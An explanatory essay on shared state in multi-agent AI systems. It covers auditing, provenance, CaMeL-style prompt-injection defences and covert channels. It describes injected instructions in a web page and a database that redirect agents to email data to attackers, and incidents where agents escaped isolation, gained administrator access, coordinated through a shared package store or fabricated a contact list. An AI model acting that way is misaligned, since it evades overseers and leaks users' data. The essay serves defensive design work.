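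This is a strong argument against deleting shared files after an incident, and against assuming that agents without a visible notebook are safer. It is a weaker argument for giving agents shared state, because a message-only tree also puts everything that passes between nodes into text, and its harness can keep all of it. The board was valuable evidence partly because the harness had no record of communication that OpenAI never intended.

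Writing also helps only if people can read it. Most of the files on the board were compressed archives, and at least 28 were encrypted. Agents can also share state without using text. A memory can consist of numerical vectors that a model can search but a person can't read, and nobody had thought to look for the random-number position that spoiled the replays. Even a readable note may link to text that has since changed, as Ash's memory file did with the "constitution".

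Finally, most review still looks at one agent at a time, and even an accurate transcript can lack information a reviewer needs. The agent that inherited the notes in July skipped a piece of code because its predecessor claimed to have inspected it. A reviewer would need the predecessor's transcript to check that claim. The investigators' searches had the same limit because the model read one context window at a time, so they had to connect the pieces afterwards by matching messages between agents.

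### Auditing one node

Suppose a node in a message-only tree gives a wrong answer, and a reviewer wants to know which input caused it. The node received a question and two replies from its children. The reviewer runs the node ten times with its original inputs, ten times with the first reply corrected or removed, and ten times with the second corrected or removed, for a total of 30 runs.

If the node also read 40 notes by other agents, testing each of them the same way would bring the total to 430 runs. These tests may still miss the cause. If two notes make the same false claim, the node will still read that claim when either note is removed. Testing every pair of notes would take another 7,800 runs, and could still miss a mistake that five agents had copied.

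The reviewer then has to find where the error began. In Ought's imagined tree of 10,101 thinkers, a reviewer who can recognise a wrong answer checks the 100 replies to the top node, picks the wrong one, and checks the 100 replies below it. If the fault lies in a single answer, checking 200 is enough. A shared store has no separate branches to follow. Each of the 40 notes may have a different writer, each writer may have read 40 earlier notes, and the reviewer has to reconstruct what the store contained each time a writer opened it.

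| Task | Node in a message-only tree | Node that read from a store with many writers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | One question and the children's replies | The same, plus every item the node opened, in the version it saw |
| Authorship | The position in the tree identifies the author | The reviewer has to match each item to a run, and names may be false |
| Influence | A reply goes to one parent, whose later messages show where it went next | Any node with access may have used the item, at any later time |
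| Integrity | The harness carried every message, so its record can be complete | Agents may have changed items, lost them or used other stores |

The left-hand column assumes that the tree is message-only. OpenAI had meant to isolate the July agents too, so a reviewer must check that the tree's nodes had no other way to communicate. If they had none, the reviewer can start with an exact list of what the node read. A store could provide the same list by logging every read and the version the agent saw. The reviewer would then not need to reconstruct the inputs, but testing 40 notes would still take 400 runs.

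## Can agents share state without losing the benefits of isolation?

Agents can share a store and still keep much of the benefit of isolation if designers control the store carefully. But each control slows the system or makes it less flexible, and none covers a store that the designers did not know their agents shared.

An orchestrator asks three subagents for a report on visits to a town's two libraries. A researcher collects figures from the web, an analyst adds them up, and a writer produces the text. All three can read and change everything in one folder, and the writer can send email.

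1. The researcher saves a data file with 12,000 visits to the first library and 8,000 to the second.
2. The analyst reads the file and saves a total of 20,000.
3. The researcher finds a newer figure of 9,000 for the second library and overwrites the old one. It also saves a web page as background. A line on the page tells readers to send any report about the libraries to an outside address.
4. The writer reads everything. It reports 20,000 visits, with 12,000 to one library and 9,000 to the other, and emails a copy to the outside address.

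The analyst's total of 20,000 was correct when the analyst wrote it, but the folder no longer contains the figures the analyst used. The figures there now add up to 21,000, and rerunning the analyst gives 21,000 too. A reviewer who opens the folder later may well conclude that the analyst made a mistake the first time.

### Versions, authors and stale results

A versioned store keeps the old data file when the researcher saves a new one, which is what Ought wanted from immutable data. If the store also records provenance, meaning who wrote each version and from what inputs, the reviewer can see that the analyst used version 1. Rerunning the analyst on version 1 gives 20,000. Most of the replay claim then holds again, as long as the store logs what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

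Agents or attackers might alter the record itself. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes an agent memory that guards against this. Each entry is signed with its writer's key and added to an append-only log whose checksum depends on all the entries, so any later change to an entry is detectable. When an entry is deleted, its fingerprint stays in the log, along with a note of what was deleted and why. The design assumes that nobody can steal the keys or tamper with the program that keeps the log. The July agents had gained administrator access to the system behind their message board, so a signed log would have helped there only if it ran on a different system.

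Provenance can also stop a file from looking more authoritative than it is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

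As a partial fix, Reid and colleagues suggest tagging each shared file with its author and the evidence behind it, so that agents can distinguish files one of them made from files they found. A tag can show that o3 was the only source for the list, but somebody still has to read the tag and doubt o3.

Once the store records inputs, it can also mark results as stale. Ought proposed this for questions and answers in a tree, and the same method works for files. When the researcher saves version 2 of the data, the store marks everything that came from version 1, including the analyst's total. The harness can then make the writer wait for a new total. This helps with the composition claim, because the writer no longer combines a total from old data with new figures.

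The drawback is repeated work, since correcting one figure can make hundreds of results stale, including many that would come out the same. Ought hoped to reuse much of the earlier work when the change was small. Stale marks spread only along links that the store has recorded. If the writer remembers the old total from an earlier conversation and never opens the file, its text will not be marked. Versions also don't stop agents from planning together, as the July agents did on a board whose messages apparently never changed.

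### Fewer writers and fewer readers

Suppose only the researcher may change the data file and only the analyst may change the total. Each agent has a clear job again, because it is responsible for its own items and cannot change anyone else's. Limiting what each agent can read also restores some of the protection that small inputs provide. The writer needs the figures and the total but not the saved web page, and if it cannot open the page, it never sees the outside address. An agent that can open only two files also learns less about what the others are doing, which makes it harder for that agent to plan across the task.

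Limits on what an agent may do must still apply when it delegates work to another agent. In *CAPMAS* (2026), agents pass on signed tokens that state what a request may do, and each agent can narrow the permission before handing over part of the work. A central service checks the token and tries to judge whether the final request still matches what the user wanted.

File permissions don't control what agents may ask of each other. The writer cannot change the data, but it can ask the researcher to change it, and the researcher may assume the request is legitimate. Security engineers call an agent in the researcher's position a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and not treating a message from another agent as proof of permission.

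A single writer can also become a bottleneck. One July team's file vanished while the only agent allowed to change it was silent. Limiting what agents can read has the same drawback as the narrow assignments in the simulated consultancy. If the saved web page also warned that the first library counts every visitor twice, the writer would repeat the inflated figure because it could not see the warning.

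### Private copies and saved environments

Each agent can instead work on its own copy of the folder and submit its changes at the end. Other agents cannot affect it while it works, so it behaves much like a message-only node whose question includes a fixed set of files. The local-job and replay claims therefore hold again for the work done before it submits its changes.

When agents work on private copies, their changes still have to be merged correctly. In the online shop example, the tester and the converter could each have finished without trouble on a private copy of the database. But a merge that just added the tester's new order to the converted prices would still store 40 cents instead of 40 dollars. Text-merging software can detect two edits to the same line, but here the agents changed different lines. A reviewer has to know what both agents were trying to do and test the combined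 result. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend checking a team's final output against the user's original request. Such review is slow, which is why Cursor dropped its merging agent.

A snapshot saves an agent's whole working environment, including its files, databases, installed software and clock. The shop's reviewer could then rerun the tester in a copy of that environment without adding another order to the real database. The snapshot has to be complete, down to details such as the position in the random-number sequence, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp's first snapshots left out.

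Snapshots also let a team return to an earlier state after something goes wrong, and Reid and colleagues advise using them this way for long tasks. Restoring one agent is not enough if its notes remain in a shared store, as happened with some July agents after a reset. A snapshot also cannot include an airline's booking system or the inbox of someone who has already received an email.

### Actions that nobody can undo

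The harness has to intervene before those actions take effect. It can hold the writer's email until a person approves it, or simulate the action first and show what would change. A reviewer can then inspect the side effect as they would an answer. Until somebody approves, the agent has only replied, which is what the local-job claim requires.

A simulation is unreliable when its copy of the outside world is inaccurate, and reviewers who receive too many requests stop reading them. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed it. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch.

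Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three levels of scrutiny:

- An agent may read public or openly shared data after a basic check.
- It needs a quick confirmation to change something in the user's own environment, if the change relies on untrusted data.
- It needs full checks and approval by more than one factor for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders, such as a payment or an email.

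They work for a security company and report no tests of these levels. The library report also shows a weakness in any such scheme. A reviewer who sees a sensible report being sent to a plausible address has little reason to refuse unless the request also shows where the address came from.

### Letting data in without letting it give orders

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which supplies that information. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data an agent will read, like the line on the library web page. CaMeL divides the agent's work among three parts.

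- A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program for the task.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each use of a tool.

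*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple program of this kind. In the example, a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting at 3pm, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat.

1. The planning model writes three steps: read the chat, find Bob's address in it, and send the message to that address.
2. The interpreter reads the chat and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address, which keeps the untrusted label.
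4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, it refuses.

A chat message that says "delete this channel" has no effect, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the chat. A message that gives an attacker's address as Bob's is more dangerous because it changes a value the program uses without changing the program itself. The system can detect this only from the value's label, which marks it as coming from the chat. But Bob's real address also came from the chat, so the same policy blocks the legitimate request, and the user has to approve the address or supply it.

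Such refusals are one reason CaMeL completes fewer tasks. Another is that the planning model has to write code for data it has never seen, so it needs each tool's output format in advance. Published results on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks with planted attacks, differ widely. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67 per cent with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, or 30 per cent, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. In a later study, five models without CaMeL completed 71 per cent on average, with individual results ranging from 23 to 89 per cent. These tests used different models and set-ups, so their figures are not directly comparable.

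*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in a system where an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four subagents. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Longer tasks make planning harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The planning model has to plan ahead for whatever the screen might show. Tracking also slows agents down, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes many current methods as impractical where a quick response matters.

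Writing the plan first also lets another program check all of it before the agent acts. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a model of every path the program could take and tests it against rules about the order of events. For example, a security team may require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step, perhaps after hours of analysis. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and returns the path that breaks the rule, so the planning model can repair the plan. It sometimes rejects safe plans because its model includes ways of running loops that would never occur.

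### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but a team can still fail even when every member uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address.

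The database agent and the orchestrator each fetched the records without their planning models seeing them. But the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. That model wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the attacker. Each agent had followed its rules, but the untrusted label was lost as the data passed between them.

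Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the composition problem arises in any team with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, if agents can use what a tool returns in their requests to each other. In such a team, some user request will let the data change another agent's plan. If the agent with the tool has a child, it can put the data into the child's instructions. If it has only a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can include them in its next request.

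Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request into an instruction and data. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planning model cannot read it. The notification agent would be told to send "the provided content" to the recipient, and could do so without its planning model seeing that content. Ought's pointers similarly let a node pass on a number without opening it.

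The table shows how often attacks succeeded in a version of AgentDojo for teams, in per cent, with 949 attacks per model and condition.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the middle column, every attack that got past CaMeL did so by crossing from one agent's data into another's instructions. On the test of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, beyond the drop from using CaMeL in each agent. For the two strongest models, the additional drop was 0.85 points.

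It is hard to tell from these figures whether the protection is worth its drawbacks for the newest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so there were no successful attacks for CaMeL to prevent. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model tested. Multi-CaMeL also still lets untrusted data determine which of the plan's existing branches an agent follows. And it covers agents that call each other in a tree, so a shared notes file would need separate protection.

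### Labels that last from one session to the next

Ouyang and Hou's memory system extends labels to stored notes. In one of their tests, an agent reads an outside document and saves a summary. In a later session, the agent finds the summary, which leads it to propose sending an email. Signing the summary does not help, because the agent did write it.

Their system therefore records each note's parents, the items that were in the agent's context window when it wrote the note. Every item has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and every link from a parent *p* to a note *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how much *p* influenced *c*. The note takes its level from its least trusted influential parent:

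trust(*c*) = max trust(*p*), over all parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*.

Here *τ* is a threshold the designer chooses. An agent may still read a note derived from an outside source, but the harness blocks sensitive actions that rely on it.

In scripted tests of three kinds of attack on memory, signatures alone stopped one kind and the full system stopped all three. There were few trials with real models. With one model, the unprotected agent sent the email in 5 of 20 trials and the protected agent in none of 20, a result compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent for the protected agent. A second model sent it in 2 of 10 trials when unprotected and in none when protected, and a third never tried to send the email.

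How long a warning lasts depends largely on the threshold. In one scripted test, the weight is 0.9 the first time an agent rewrites the note and falls by 30 per cent with each later rewrite, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the warning survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth, when the system treats the note as trusted because it no longer has an influential parent. Designers can avoid this by giving every parent a weight of 1, but then a note inherits the label of anything the agent happened to have open.

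The method in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) traces influence through memory after the agents have acted. It looks for copied text, changes of meaning and effects on decisions. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it found more of the paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions than a system that relied on labels. It can help an investigator, but it runs too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

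Neither approach would have stopped the hospital agent from misapplying the "last year" rule. The rule came from a legitimate user, and it led to a wrong answer rather than a forbidden action. A label showing which user the rule came from would at least have given the agent or a reviewer a reason to check whether it applied to anyone else.

### The library report again

Now the three subagents repeat their work with versions, provenance and limited rights.

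1. The researcher saves version 1 of the data. The analyst saves a total of 20,000, and the store records that it came from version 1.
2. The researcher saves version 2 with the new figure. The store marks the total as stale, and the analyst replaces it with 21,000.
3. The writer may read only the data and the total. The harness gives it the current version of each, and it reports 21,000 visits.
4. The web page stays with the researcher. If the researcher copies the outside address into the data file, the address keeps its label, and the harness asks a person before the writer can send anything there.

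| What a reviewer wants to know | Free reading and writing | Versions, provenance and limited rights |
|---|---|---|
| Was the first total right? | The figures behind it are gone | Rerun the analyst on version 1 and get 20,000 |
| What else used the old figure? | Reread every file and transcript | List the items that came from version 1 |
| Did the web page supply the email address? | Search the writer's transcript for clues | Check the label on the address |
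| Where could an error in the report have come from? | Any file that any agent changed | The report's recorded inputs, and then theirs |

The team could go further and limit the data file to two numbers. Reid and colleagues recommend such fixed formats for passing work between agents. A pair of numbers leaves hardly any room for an instruction, but also no room for a warning that one library counts everybody twice. And if the website's figure of 9,000 is wrong, the report will be wrong even though all the checks in the table pass, but the reviewer can find out which website the figure came from.

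### Services that agents share by accident

These rules cover only the folder. The three subagents may also install software from the same package store, and the July agents used such a store as a message board. Rules about who could write to which shared file would not have prevented that.

Agents can pass information through almost any service they share if one can change something that another can observe. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that leaks a secret number by requesting a web page that many times. Each request is harmless, but anyone who can see the server's log can count them. Labels can fail in a similar way, because a harness that labels everything from the package store as trusted will also give that label to a message that another agent has left there.

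To keep agents isolated, designers have to list every service the agents can reach and, where possible, give each agent its own copy or read-only access. They can test the isolation by having one agent leave a harmless marker in each service and checking whether another agent can find it. This costs money and is inconvenient, and the list will go out of date whenever somebody adds a tool.

The Australian report, published on 10 August 2026, includes shared tool registries among the routes by which harmful content can pass between agents that have no direct contact. Its advice for organisations that run their own agents goes beyond file permissions:

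- Give every running agent its own identity, and not just every model, so that logs can tell identical agents apart.
- Make sure that shutting down an orchestrator also shuts down its subagents.
- Limit how long agents can run, how many can run at once and what resources they can use.
- Test the whole team together, with deliberate faults in its memory, tools and messages.

The government funded the report but has not committed to this advice. Some of it would have had limited effect in July. The agents had no common orchestrator to send a shutdown signal. Time limits would have stopped individual agents but left their messages for later agents to find.

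Cotra, one of the July investigators, doubts that better barriers can be enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same. She wants common minimum standards and research into training models that are not motivated to cheat. Her argument applies to agents that are trying to get around the rules, which the library subagents were not doing. Most of what went wrong in their folder was the sort of accident that versions and limited rights can prevent.
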